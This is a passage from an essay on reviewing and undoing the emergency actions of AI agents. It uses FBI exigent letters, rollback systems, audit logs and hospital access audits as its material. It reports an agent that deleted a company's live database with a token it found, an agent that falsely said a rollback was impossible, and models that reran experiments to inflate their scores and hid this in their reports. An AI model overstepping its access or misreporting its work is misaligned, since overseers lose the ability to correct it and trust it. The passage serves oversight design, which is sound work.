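Some of the emergencies were real. The FBI dealt with hundreds of threats a year, and the unit helped with bomb threats, kidnappings and a plot to detonate explosives. Fine acknowledged that the FBI had used some of the records to evaluate some of the most serious terrorist threats of those years. But the law already had a provision for cases of danger to life, and using it would have spared the unit the follow-up paperwork. The unit also used exigent letters and informal requests for hundreds of numbers linked to a terrorist who was already dead, and the supervisors of that operation said it wasn't an emergency.

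Defenders also pointed to the small number of exigent letters. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Inspector General's Independent Report on the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2007), Representative Lamar Smith compared the 739 exigent letters known at the time with 143,074 national security letters from 2003 to 2005, a ratio of about 1 to 200. The comparison understates the problem because one exigent letter could list many phone numbers. The 739 letters covered about 3,000 phone numbers, roughly 2% of Smith's total, and investigators hadn't yet counted requests made without a letter.

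Smith also stressed that the inspector general had found no evidence that anyone at the FBI intended to break the law, and prosecutors later declined to charge anybody. This is a reasonable defence of many of the people who signed the letters, but it is less reassuring about the procedure, because hundreds of improper letters went out even though most signers apparently thought they were following an approved practice. An AI agent with no hidden motive could cause the same trouble by following a bad template.

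After reading a draft of the 2010 report, the FBI argued for the first time that companies could lawfully have disclosed some of the records without legal process or an emergency. Justice Department lawyers agreed that this was true in certain circumstances, which remain classified. But the FBI had never relied on this authority when it requested the records, so the argument can't have influenced anyone who signed a letter. Whoever reviews an agent's emergency action should likewise judge it on the grounds the agent recorded at the time, even if someone finds a better justification later.

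### What changed after 2007

The inspector general's first report appeared in March 2007. The FBI then banned letters that promised later legal process, issued clear guidance on emergencies and trained its staff. By January 2008 the phone company employees had left the FBI's offices.

The FBI also reviewed the 4,379 numbers listed in exigent and blanket letters. It deleted the records for nearly 20% of them because it found no national security investigation that was open at the time of the request, and none that it could connect to the request years later. It apparently kept some records because a later investigation gave it a reason to want them, even though nobody had properly approved the original request. Fine considered the process reasonable given the mess the FBI had to sort out.

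The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2014) found that the FBI and the department had fully carried out eight of the office's 13 recommendations on exigent letters. Three of the other five needed better training and guidance on the law.

Compliance with the rules for ordinary national security letters had improved substantially by 2008 and 2009. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General attributed most of the improvement to new software, which guides staff through the steps in order, fills in some fields and helps to ensure that a lawyer and a supervisor review each letter. The software couldn't catch every mistake. For example, a mistyped phone number could still bring in a stranger's records. But it worked much better than the 2005 tracking database, probably because staff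 couldn't get a letter without using it. Using the old database was extra work, and staff could make requests without it.

### Questions to ask of an agent system

The FBI's failures suggest several checks for a company that wants to let AI agents act before approval.

- Does an unreviewed action expire or stand? The FBI kept phone records for years whether or not anybody approved the request. If an agent copies data in an emergency, the system should lock the copies until someone rules on them.

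- Who suffers if the review doesn't happen? FBI investigators already had their records, so the backlog was somebody else's problem. A company could suspend a team's emergency permission until it has dealt with its overdue cases.

- Does the agent have to give facts that somebody can check? A box marked "urgent" is as easy to fill in as an exigent letter. The destination of the data and the times of two unanswered calls are harder to get wrong without anyone noticing.

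- Does the checker see anything besides the agent's own account? Phone company employees often had only the FBI's word.

- Who approved the rule, and for what? Developers copy settings from one project to another, so a permission that somebody approved for a test server can end up on a live one. Each emergency permission should name the person who granted it and the systems it covers.

- Can the agent get the same result without leaving a record? An agent that can't copy a customer file might still ask a search tool to summarise it. The audit log should cover every tool that can reach the file, including those that only let the agent look.

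- Can the agent tell a question from an instruction? If an engineer asks whether it could disconnect a server, it should answer and leave the server alone.

- Does each approval show when someone gave it and what they looked at? The log should record the times of the action and the approval separately, and nobody should be able to backdate either. One signature on 700 actions should count as 700 unreviewed actions unless the reviewer opened them.

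## Undoing what an agent has done

When a reviewer rejects an emergency action, somebody has to undo it. Once the FBI had found the phone records it should never have had, it could delete them. But an agent's actions change systems that other people keep using. If an engineer decides at noon that the agent was wrong to step in at 2 a.m., she has to remove its changes without damaging the work her colleagues have done in the ten hours since.

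Engineers have three main ways to undo what an agent has done. They can save a copy of the system beforehand and return to it, hold the agent's changes back until someone approves them, or take new actions that offset the old ones.

### Saved snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment, for example every file in a folder or every record in a database. To undo the agent's work, an engineer replaces the current state with the copy. This is the easiest method to use because she doesn't need to know what the agent did. But the company has to store the copy, and whoever restores it needs permission to overwrite the whole system.

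Patil and colleagues built GoEx so that people could judge an agent's actions afterwards. It saves versions of files with Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. Git only tracks the folder where someone has set it up, so GoEx confines the agent to that folder. Actions on outside services are harder to undo. A company can't take a snapshot of Gmail, for example, because Google controls the servers. Patil and colleagues suggest saving a local copy of an email before the agent deletes it, so that the user can get it back.

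Snapshots can also miss changes. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) scripted five agent mistakes, undid them by different methods and checked whether the work could continue. Two Git commands for returning to an earlier version failed in all 15 trials. They typically left 73 differences behind, because Git leaves untracked files alone. Adding a command that deletes those files worked in 12 trials, but it failed when the mistake had changed a file's permissions, which Git doesn't fully record.

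### Holding changes back

Databases let a program group several changes into a transaction, then either commit them all, making them permanent, or abandon them, leaving the data as it was. GoEx can keep an agent's transaction open until the user has seen the result. This is more reliable than asking a model how to reverse the change, but other users of the database may have to wait for that user to decide.

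Chen and colleagues' program, also called Cordon, applies the idea to an agent's whole task. The agent edits a shadow copy of the files, and anything it tries to send goes into an outbox. The program also records which earlier results each step used. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks everything together and either applies the edits to the real files and sends the messages, or discards both.

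Suppose an agent reads error logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message for the engineers' chat channel. Each step looks harmless on its own, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon can block the message because its records link the message to the logs.

The researchers built 45 tasks with such risks, and an unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in every one. Imitations of existing defences, such as checks on individual commands, stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the problem Cordon addresses, so it would probably stop a smaller share of harmful effects in ordinary use. Under a policy of approving every request, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26, including the wait for approval. Cordon did not measurably change the agent's success on two sets of ordinary tasks.

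In an emergency, though, holding a change back amounts to requiring prior approval, and a leak continues while the disconnection waits in an outbox. The method suits the parts of an agent's response that can wait, such as telling customers.

### Compensating actions in reverse order

Compensating actions, such as refunds, suit changes that take effect at once in a system the company doesn't control. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to organise them for long database jobs, which they called a saga. They split a job into steps T₁, T₂, … Tₙ, each of which takes effect on its own, and paired each step with a compensating action C₁, C₂, … Cₙ. If a step fails, the program compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. If T₃ fails, for example, the full sequence is

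T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. When a reviewer rejects an agent's finished work, every step has already taken effect, so the sequence runs from Cₙ back to C₁.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of AI agents that plan something together, such as a trip. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and the train. To do this, it stores the bookings and, for each step, the inputs, outputs, reasoning and the compensating action that would reverse it. It also records which steps depend on which, so that it can find the bookings that a failure affects. According to *POLAR* (2026), a later paper on preventing risky tool use, SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it draws up the plan.

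GoEx uses compensating actions too. For a web service, it looks up the reverse command in a list, and if there isn't one, it asks the model to write it. Getting the reversal right can depend on small details, such as how many Slack messages to delete. For files and databases, GoEx can try the action and its reversal on a copy first. But the same model writes the action, the reversal and the test, so one misunderstanding could make all three wrong. Developers who need a guarantee can limit the agent to actions whose reversals they have written themselves.

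Compensating actions also need their own permissions. A program that is allowed to book a hotel room but not cancel one can't undo its booking. GoEx stores the user's access keys on the user's device and supplies only those that a task needs, although it picks them by searching the request for the name of the service.

### How well undoing works

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods. Developers label each kind of action in advance. Reversible actions, such as booking a hotel, run immediately, and the program compensates for them if the task fails. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, wait until the whole task is ready to commit. Until then, the agent sees a notice that the email is queued.

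The team tested this on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, where each use of a tool had a 30% chance of going wrong. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no stray or duplicate effects. In a separate test, they made 500 attempts to send an email that should never go out, for example because an earlier step had failed.

| Method | Clean successes out of 30 | Unwanted emails sent out of 500 |
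|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 17 | 0 |
| Restore the agent's saved state and retry | 16 | 200 |
| Saga | 2 | 400 |
| No protection | 0 | 500 |

Restoring the agent's saved state worked almost as well as Atomix on the shop tasks, but it sent many unwanted emails because the agent repeated steps that had already taken effect. The saga did worse because a sent email can't be undone by a later action. Atomix added only about seven millionths of a second to each step. Faults were far more frequent in the tests than in normal use, and the team wrote its own versions of the rival methods.

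Atomix depends heavily on the labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email, 300 of the 500 went out. Compensation can also fail without anyone noticing. In another test, with failures injected into the compensating actions, a version of Atomix without its usual checks reported 36 of 600 transactions as clean when they had left effects behind. A reviewer therefore needs to know both whether the undoing started and whether it worked.

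In these tests, a program decided almost immediately whether to commit each task. A human reviewer may take hours, and Atomix makes later work on the same data wait until the earlier work is final. A busy company could not delay work on its records for that long.

Quick reversals can also help an agent do its job. STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services, treats each attempted repair as a transaction. A separate undo agent keeps a list of the actions so far and reverses them if the fault gets worse. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS's success rate on two benchmarks was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. *SREGym* (2026), a newer benchmark, found success rates from 40.4% to 78.5% across combinations of agents and models. STRATUS was best when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers credit to its ability to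 undo and retry. It was worst when it ran on a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, which suggests that undoing failed repairs is of limited use if the model can't find one that works.

Recovery has a much poorer record in everyday use. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people relying on a recovery feature while using an agent. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback fully succeeded in one of 15 reports. In one failure, a user of the coding tool Kilo Code found that its "revert" command undid the main agent's edits but not those of the helper agents that the main agent had started.

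Most of the reports came from complaints on GitHub, where people write when something breaks, so the true success rate is surely higher. What the tools lack is firmer evidence, since none of the 38 working systems Hapuarachchi examined could compensate for an agent's effects on outside services. Logs had the best record, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they let people see what had happened and repair it themselves.

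### Rolling back the night's work

Suppose that at 2 a.m. the agent isolated the server, changed the password the server uses to reach the customer database, and emailed customers to warn them of a leak. At noon the engineer concludes that the transfer was a harmless backup and rejects all three actions.

| Action | What the company needs to have stored | What the engineer can do | What remains |
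|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated the server | The old network settings | Restore them | Ten hours of lost service |
| Changed the password | A list of the programs that use it | Issue another password and update those programs | Jobs that failed overnight |
| Emailed customers | The text and the recipients | Send a correction | Customers have read the warning |

The engineer can reverse the isolation, but she can't recover the service lost in the meantime. She could restore the old password, but if she is wrong about the backup, an intruder may know that password. Setting a new one is safer, and it offsets the agent's change without restoring the earlier state. She can't undo the email, because some customers will have already closed their accounts or told their friends, and others won't believe the correction.

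She should replace the password before she reconnects the server, or the server's programs will keep trying the old one and may lock the account. This follows the saga method of undoing steps in reverse order. The correction to customers depends on neither step, so she can send it as soon as she is sure.

With Atomix's labels, the email would have waited in the queue and there would be nothing to correct. But if the leak had been real, customers would have learned about it ten hours later, though most of them were asleep for much of that time.

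### When other people have made changes since

Restoring a snapshot becomes dangerous once other people have used the system since it was taken. Suppose the company keeps all its logins in one account database, and the agent saved a snapshot of it at 2 a.m. before changing the server's password. That morning, twelve employees change their own passwords. The personnel department creates accounts for three new employees and closes the account of a man it has just dismissed.

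If the engineer restores the snapshot at noon, the server's old password comes back. But the three new employees lose their accounts, the twelve old passwords work again, and the dismissed man can log in.

By noon, the database contains the agent's change and everyone else's changes since 2 a.m. Restoring the 2 a.m. snapshot would erase both, but the engineer wants to keep everyone else's changes. A compensating action reverses only the agent's change.

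Removing the agent's change works only if nobody has built on it. If an administrator has since copied the new password into three other programs, removing that password would break all three. A map of dependencies like Chang and Geng's would show the engineer this problem, but only if it included changes made by people as well as agents.

Hapuarachchi describes a user of the coding tool Aider who ran its undo command to reverse a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved work. In *Accidentally mounted an old volume snapshot, need help restoring correct data* (2026), a customer of the hosting company Railway asked how to recover a year of missing records without losing the last few days of changes. The customer had exported the current data first.

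An engineer who has to use a snapshot should do the same, and copy the valid changes across afterwards. Railway's restore procedure makes this possible because it keeps the data it replaces. But it also removes any backups newer than the one restored, so the engineer should choose the backup carefully.

### Why the deadline has to be short

The chance of a clean rollback falls as people go on working. Suppose that once the office opens at 9 a.m., changes that conflict with the agent's arrive at random, one every two hours on average. The chance that none has arrived after t hours is then

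e^(−t/2)

That gives a 61% chance of a clean rollback after one hour, 22% by noon and under 2% after eight hours. To keep the chance at 90% or more, the engineer would have to decide within about 13 minutes of the office opening. Real changes aren't this regular, but whatever the exact curve, the single figure that the earlier rule for acting or asking used for the chance of undoing a mistake is right only for a review at a particular time.

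So the review deadline should leave enough time to undo the action before its effects spread. If reconnecting the server and replacing the password takes half an hour, the engineer should decide by 8:30 a.m. If she waits until noon, her colleagues will make their changes during those three and a half hours.

*NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that a language model operates, proposes that every outside service state in advance how long an action stays reversible. If one service calls another, the shorter limit applies to both. A company could use these limits to set its review deadlines. If it can cancel a payment for 24 hours and recover a deleted file for 48, a task that includes both needs a ruling within 24 hours. A seven-day deadline like FISA's would be too late to undo either action.

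When nobody can review the action in time, the company could slow the spread of its effects, for example by blocking other changes to the server's password until the engineer has decided. This would slightly inconvenience colleagues for a few hours. If this isn't practical, the action isn't really reversible and the agent should ask first.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent destroyed the live data and, it seemed, the backups of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. When a login didn't match what the system expected, the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway,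 which hosted PocketOS's data.

The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full control of the account. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the live database. The deletion took a single command and nine seconds. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, adds that the volume had the same name in the test and live systems.

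This was plain overreach and not an emergency action, but it tested how well a company could recover.

Crane wrote his account about 30 hours later, when he believed the recent backups were gone too. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

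Railway restored the data the next day. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who agree that this took no more than about 30 minutes once Cooper got involved. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS recovered all its data. He explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable.

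PocketOS got its data back after about two days, though many retellings stop at Crane's first post and leave the impression that it was lost for good. In the meantime, the company took bookings on the old copy. Abdelwahab doesn't explain how anyone merged those bookings with the recovered database, which is the problem the engineer faced with her account database.

### Keeping recovery out of the agent's reach

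PocketOS got its data back because a copy existed that the agent's token couldn't destroy. Any emergency rule must therefore prevent the agent from deleting, overwriting or switching off whatever the company would need to undo its actions. The agent may take a snapshot before it acts, but deleting a snapshot should require an account the agent can't log in to.

The permissions on the agent's token also matter. Crane complains that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that they could be limited to a single project and environment, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it the broadest permissions. A token limited to the test environment would probably have prevented the deletion.

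Railway already had another safeguard. If a person used its website to delete a volume, the company kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. A deletion request sent by a program, like the agent's, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both, and delayed the deletion of backups too. A delay like this protects a company only if the agent can't cancel it.

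Systems that hold changes back have the same weakness. Cordon and Atomix can delay only the actions that pass through them, so an agent that finds a token in a stray file and contacts an outside service directly, as this one did, would bypass the outbox.

A company should also check its recovery plan before needing it. Another Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told the customer that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent. Crane got a different answer after a post that drew millions of views. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted records inside a database asked for the same help as PocketOS. The reply was that this case was very different because Railway's safeguards covered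 the loss of a whole volume.

An agent can be wrong about whether an action can be undone, so its opinion is no substitute for a test. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes and told the owner, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back. An agent could as easily make the opposite mistake and delete something because it wrongly believes that a backup exists.

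### What no rollback reaches

Restoring all the data can't undo what happened while it was missing. On the Saturday after the deletion, a day before the recovery, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were.

Disclosure cannot be undone either. If an agent sends a file to the wrong person, the company can replace any passwords in it, but the recipient still knows the rest. Restoring the company's files also does not remove what the agent learned from them.

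Physical effects can outlast a rollback too. If the isolated server controlled the freezers in a food warehouse, the engineer could reconnect it in a minute and still have to throw away the stock.

Payments and messages lie in between, because the outcome depends on what other people do next. A bank can return a mistaken payment to a supplier, but by then the supplier may have shipped the goods. Several irreversible actions together are worse because, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out, a program has to release them one at a time, so the first may go through and the second fail. An agent might cancel an old insurance policy and then be unable to buy the new one.

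Better backups don't help with any of this, so the company has to limit the damage in advance, for example by allowing the agent only one emergency payment of up to 500 dollars a night.

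## Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards

An engineer reviewing a decision that an agent made at 2 a.m., while she was asleep, relies on the audit log. If the log is incomplete, she may approve a bad decision or reverse a good one.

### What the log has to hold

A reviewer can rarely tell from a command alone why the agent ran it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, therefore records the whole sequence of steps. The log has to preserve, in order, what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, which person it consulted and where the command ran.

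For an emergency action, the agent should also write down why the case is urgent before it acts. If it writes its reasons at 8 a.m., when everyone knows whether the leak was real, it can choose the ones that fit. Under the earlier rule about two people failing to answer for ten minutes, the log might look like this:

| Time | Entry | Where the engineer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1:48 | Customer records start leaving for an unlisted address | Traffic records on the network equipment |
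| 1:49, 1:50 | Calls to the engineer and her manager, with the numbers dialled; no answer | The phone system's call list |
| 2:00 | Grounds: a 60% chance of a leak, ten minutes without an answer, isolation preferred to wiping | A timestamp from an outside service |
| 2:01 | The command that isolated the server, and its result | The network settings |
| 2:02 | The flow stops; customers' orders start to fail | Traffic and sales records |

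The log should include the numbers the agent dialled, because calling the wrong extension twice would also produce two unanswered calls. The 60% estimate is more useful than a note that a leak seemed "likely", because the company can check it against later events. If the agent has rated fifty alarms at about 60%, roughly thirty should be real. If only ten are, the agent is badly overconfident, and its next estimate of 60% shouldn't be enough to justify acting.

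### Making changes visible

Somebody might alter the log later, whether it's the agent or an employee who is embarrassed by what the agent did. The usual defence is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing one letter of the data gives a completely different fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that runs on a separate machine, approves or refuses an agent's actions, and adds a row to its log for each decision. Each row includes the hash of the row before it, so the hash of row n is

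hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, contents of row n)

where SHA-256 is a standard way of calculating hashes. Suppose somebody edits row 3 to add a phone call that never happened. The row no longer matches its hash. If they recalculate the hash, row 4 still contains the old one. Deleting a row leaves a gap in the numbering. A checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break.

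Someone with full control of the log could recalculate every row. The company can catch this by regularly copying the latest hash to a place where nobody can change it, such as a public log, because a rewritten chain would end in a different hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that if the operator runs the log itself, auditors still have to trust the operator. Timestamps from an independent service also establish the order of events. If the service stamps the hash of the agent's reasons at 2 a.m., nobody can replace them with better ones at noon without being detected.

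None of this takes much storage. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that arranges the hashes in a tree, so a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the log of an emergency may contain data the agent shouldn't have seen. In aiAuthZ, a program clears the encrypted contents of old rows but keeps the rows and their hashes. Auditors can still prove that the agent opened a file, even though nobody can read the contents from the log any more.

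An honest operator also has reasons to want such a log. *AUDITA* (2026) traces the idea to PeerReview, a system in which networked computers signed all their messages and recorded them in tamper-evident logs, which other computers audited. A computer that had followed the rules could always refute a false accusation. A draft internet standard for agents' audit records now maps them to the logging requirements of the EU's AI Act.

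But a hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this by showing that if an agent's software leaves out a forbidden action, the signed entries are the same as if the action had never happened, so every check still passes. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, and a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

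A single authentic entry can prove that an agent broke a rule, but to show that it broke none, the company needs independent records that would have captured any violation. In the server example, those are the call list and the network equipment's records.

### The agent's own account

Agents also write summaries of their work, and a busy reviewer will be tempted to read only those. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that shows the danger of this. Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a language model. Neither came close to a recent human method that they hadn't seen.

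Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a weak method look better. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its final write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some results, while Sol didn't mention its own at all. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were.

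Owen and Bye say that the accounts of novelty "weren't directly untrue". The problem was what they left out, so an engineer could check every sentence of an agent's report, find nothing wrong, and still be misled. This was one research task, and reporting on an emergency is different. But an agent that has just cut off a live server also has a decision to justify, and it could easily leave out a message from the engineer about a planned backup.

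Reading the full transcript helped Epoch's researchers a lot. It may not always help, because an agent can act on a reason it never writes down.

### How much a sample catches

A company with thousands of agent actions a day can't read every log, so it may check a random sample. Let s be the share of actions it samples, d the chance that a reviewer who reads a bad action recognises it as bad, and k the number of bad actions. Reviewers catch any particular bad action with probability sd. The chance that they catch at least one is therefore

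1 − (1 − sd)ᵏ

If a review samples 5% of actions and has a 60% chance of recognising each bad action in the sample, its chance of catching at least one of 20 bad actions is about 46%. It is therefore slightly more likely to miss all 20 than to catch any. The table shows how the result changes.

| Share sampled | Chance of recognising a bad action | Bad actions | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
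| 5% | 60% | 20 | 46% |
| 5% | 90% | 20 | 60% |
| 10% | 60% | 20 | 71% |
| 25% | 60% | 20 | 96% |
| 5% | 60% | 1 | 3% |
| 100% | 60% | 1 | 60% |

Reviewing a sample of an agent's actions is a decent way to discover that it keeps making bad decisions, since finding one bad decision can prompt reviewers to read the rest. But sampling is nearly useless against a single disastrous decision. So a company can sample an agent's routine work, but it should review every emergency action.

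The formula assumes that each reading is a fresh chance to notice the problem, but reviewers may have a blind spot. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they understand a certain kind of fault, and if they don't, they miss it every time. With 20 bad actions of that kind, a 5% sample then has only a 38% chance of catching at least one. Reading everything raises that to only 60%, but adding a second reviewer with a different background might raise it further.

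### When reviews pile up

Suppose 50 emergency actions arrive each day and reviewers clear 40, oldest first. The queue grows by 10 a day, so after t days a new action waits 10t/40, or t/4, days for review. The wait passes seven days on about day 28, when the queue holds 280 actions.

If the company has a seven-day deadline like FISA's, 10 of every 50 actions then reach it without a ruling. The other 40 get a ruling after a week, when a clean rollback is unlikely, so a one-fifth shortage of reviews eventually makes nearly every review too late.

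Reviewing the newest actions first would be better. The reviewers would rule on 40 actions the same day the agent took them, and the same number as before would go unreviewed. Better still, they could start with the actions that will soon become hard to undo.

Reviewers can also clear the queue by working faster. Going from 40 cases to 50 in an eight-hour day cuts the time for each from 12 minutes to less than 10. The backlog figures would improve, but reviewers would probably be less likely to recognise a bad action, and nobody would notice unless the company tested for it.

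Software can do some of the reviewing. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a 2011 study in which Fabbri and LeFevre generated explanations for why hospital staff had opened patients' records. The explanations could account for over 94% of the accesses. If software could explain the same share of agents' actions, people would have to examine only about three of the 50 daily cases. The real number would be higher because emergency actions are unusual and a plausible explanation doesn't prove that an action was proper.

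The company can also cap the number of emergency actions at what its reviewers can handle. Once 40 actions are waiting for review, the agents go back to asking before they act. Managers who want their agents to act more freely would have to pay for more reviewers.

### If nobody rules in time

When the deadline passes without a ruling, the action can either stand or lapse. Neither default suits every case.

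Suppose 80% of the agent's isolations turn out to be justified, and nobody has reviewed the latest one by the deadline. If the server stays isolated, there is a 20% chance that the company needlessly loses another day of service. At 5,000 dollars a day, the average loss is 1,000 dollars. If the isolation lapses and the server goes back online, there is an 80% chance that a real leak resumes. If that would cost 100,000 dollars, the average loss is 80,000 dollars, so the server should stay isolated.

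By contrast, the agent's access to the private messages it copied while tracing the leak should lapse by default. Locking the copies does very little harm, since a reviewer can unlock them later.

If actions lapse unless approved, the people who benefit from them also have a reason to press the reviewer for a decision. That incentive was missing with the FBI's exigent letters. When an isolation has to stay in place for safety, the company can create pressure in another way, such as by sending overdue cases to the head of the department every morning.

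### Judging after the event

By the time the engineer reviews the isolation, she probably knows whether the leak was real. The US Supreme Court discussed this problem of hindsight in Beck v. Ohio (1964). Police in Cleveland had arrested William Beck without a warrant and found illegal betting slips on him. The court reversed his conviction because the officer who testified hadn't explained what an informant had told the police. It also warned that justifying an arrest afterwards is much less reliable than convincing a judge beforehand, since hindsight can subtly influence the decision.

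Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, tested this worry on 900 state and federal judges. In three experiments with hypothetical cases, the judges decided whether police had probable cause for a search. Some ruled before knowing what the search would find, as if issuing a warrant, while others ruled knowing what it had found. The two groups made similar rulings, although earlier research on hindsight suggested that knowing the outcome would sway the judges.

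Hindsight didn't change the judges' rulings in these experiments, which is encouraging for retroactive review, but it did distort their estimates of how likely the search had been to succeed. Their rulings may have stayed steady because probable cause is a familiar legal standard with a lot of precedent. The rule for isolating a server has no such precedent and depends directly on a probability, so a reviewer has to make the kind of estimate that hindsight distorts.

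Other experiments are less encouraging. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that knowing the outcome of a criminal case biased judges' views on whether somebody had been negligent. Negligence depends on how foreseeable the harm was, which is again a matter of probability. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, found that judges struggled to disregard information they were legally required to ignore, and an engineer with no legal training is unlikely to do better.

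A company can avoid this problem by withholding the outcome from the reviewer. A colleague from another team, who hasn't heard what happened, reads the log up to 2:00 and judges whether the agent had good grounds to isolate the server. The engineer then reads the rest and decides what to do with the server. She may well reconnect it even if her colleague found that the agent was right to isolate it.

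*Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) argues that outcomes can be real evidence about the quality of a decision, because bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones do. The strength of that evidence depends on how many outcomes there are. Suppose a careful agent's isolations turn out to be false alarms 40% of the time and a careless agent's 80% of the time, and the company thinks its agent is equally likely to be either. One false alarm raises the chance that it is careless from 50% to 67%. Eight false alarms in ten isolations raise it to about 97%. Reviewers should therefore give a single outcome little weight when they judge a single action, but look at the whole record when they decide whether the agent should keep its emergency permission.

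### Emergency access in hospitals

Hospitals have used break-the-glass overrides for many years. In some systems, a doctor who urgently needs the file of a patient who isn't normally in her care can open it by entering a reason, and the hospital is supposed to review the access afterwards.

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system. They found that staff used such overrides too often, and in too many parts of the organisation, for them to be considered exceptions. The log was too large, and the recorded reasons too uninformative, to audit properly.

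Norway's auditor general found similar problems in 2014. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* covers four hospital trusts, including those in Oslo and Bergen. All four had written procedures that required routine checks of the logs, but none carried out systematic checks on its own initiative. They made few checks, mostly at the request of patients. The auditors concluded that it was almost a matter of chance whether a trust would discover snooping.

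The reasons in the logs were little help. Staff either chose a reason from a list that didn't fit their work well or typed their own, and the system accepted any word or character. In two of the trusts, employees had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, so the log could show the wrong person. At the University Hospital of North Norway, after one employee opened a file this way, other staff could open it for the next 24 hours without giving a reason.

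Much of this access wasn't for emergencies in the strict sense. The trusts had one category for true emergencies and an intermediate one for staff who needed a file outside their normal access, but staff often didn't know which to use. Many probably had a good reason to open the file, and their ordinary permissions were too narrow for the way they worked. If an agent declares an emergency every night to do the same harmless job, the company should consider giving it ordinary permission for that job. Otherwise reviewers will struggle to find the few cases that matter among the routine ones.

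Checking can work well when it is quick. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) describes a trial at a large academic medical centre, where monitoring software flagged 444 employees for opening records without permission. About half received an email that night saying that the hospital had noticed and that this was a privacy violation. Over the seven-month trial, 4 of the 219 who got the email did it again (2%), compared with 90 of the 225 who didn't (40%).

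A single email made this large difference, and the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over. However, the trial covered only one hospital, and Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Nearly all the repeat violations involved the same patient as the first, so the warning mostly stopped people from reopening the same patient's file.

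An agent may not remember a warning the next day, so the company would have to change the agent's settings or instructions instead. The timing still matters. In the group that got no email, 27% of the repeat violations came within ten days of the first. If a reviewer takes a month to reject an agent's action, the agent has time to repeat it.

### FBI searches under Section 702

The largest public record of later audit concerns the FBI's searches of data collected under Section 702 of FISA. These searches aren't emergency actions. Section 702 lets US intelligence agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The collection includes messages these foreigners exchange with Americans, and the FBI can search its share for an American's name, phone number or email address. The FBI has admitted to improperly searching for people involved in the Capitol riot of January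 2021 and for people arrested at the racial justice protests of 2020, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

The number of searches has since fallen enormously. The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans' data last year* (2026) gives the full series:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Change |
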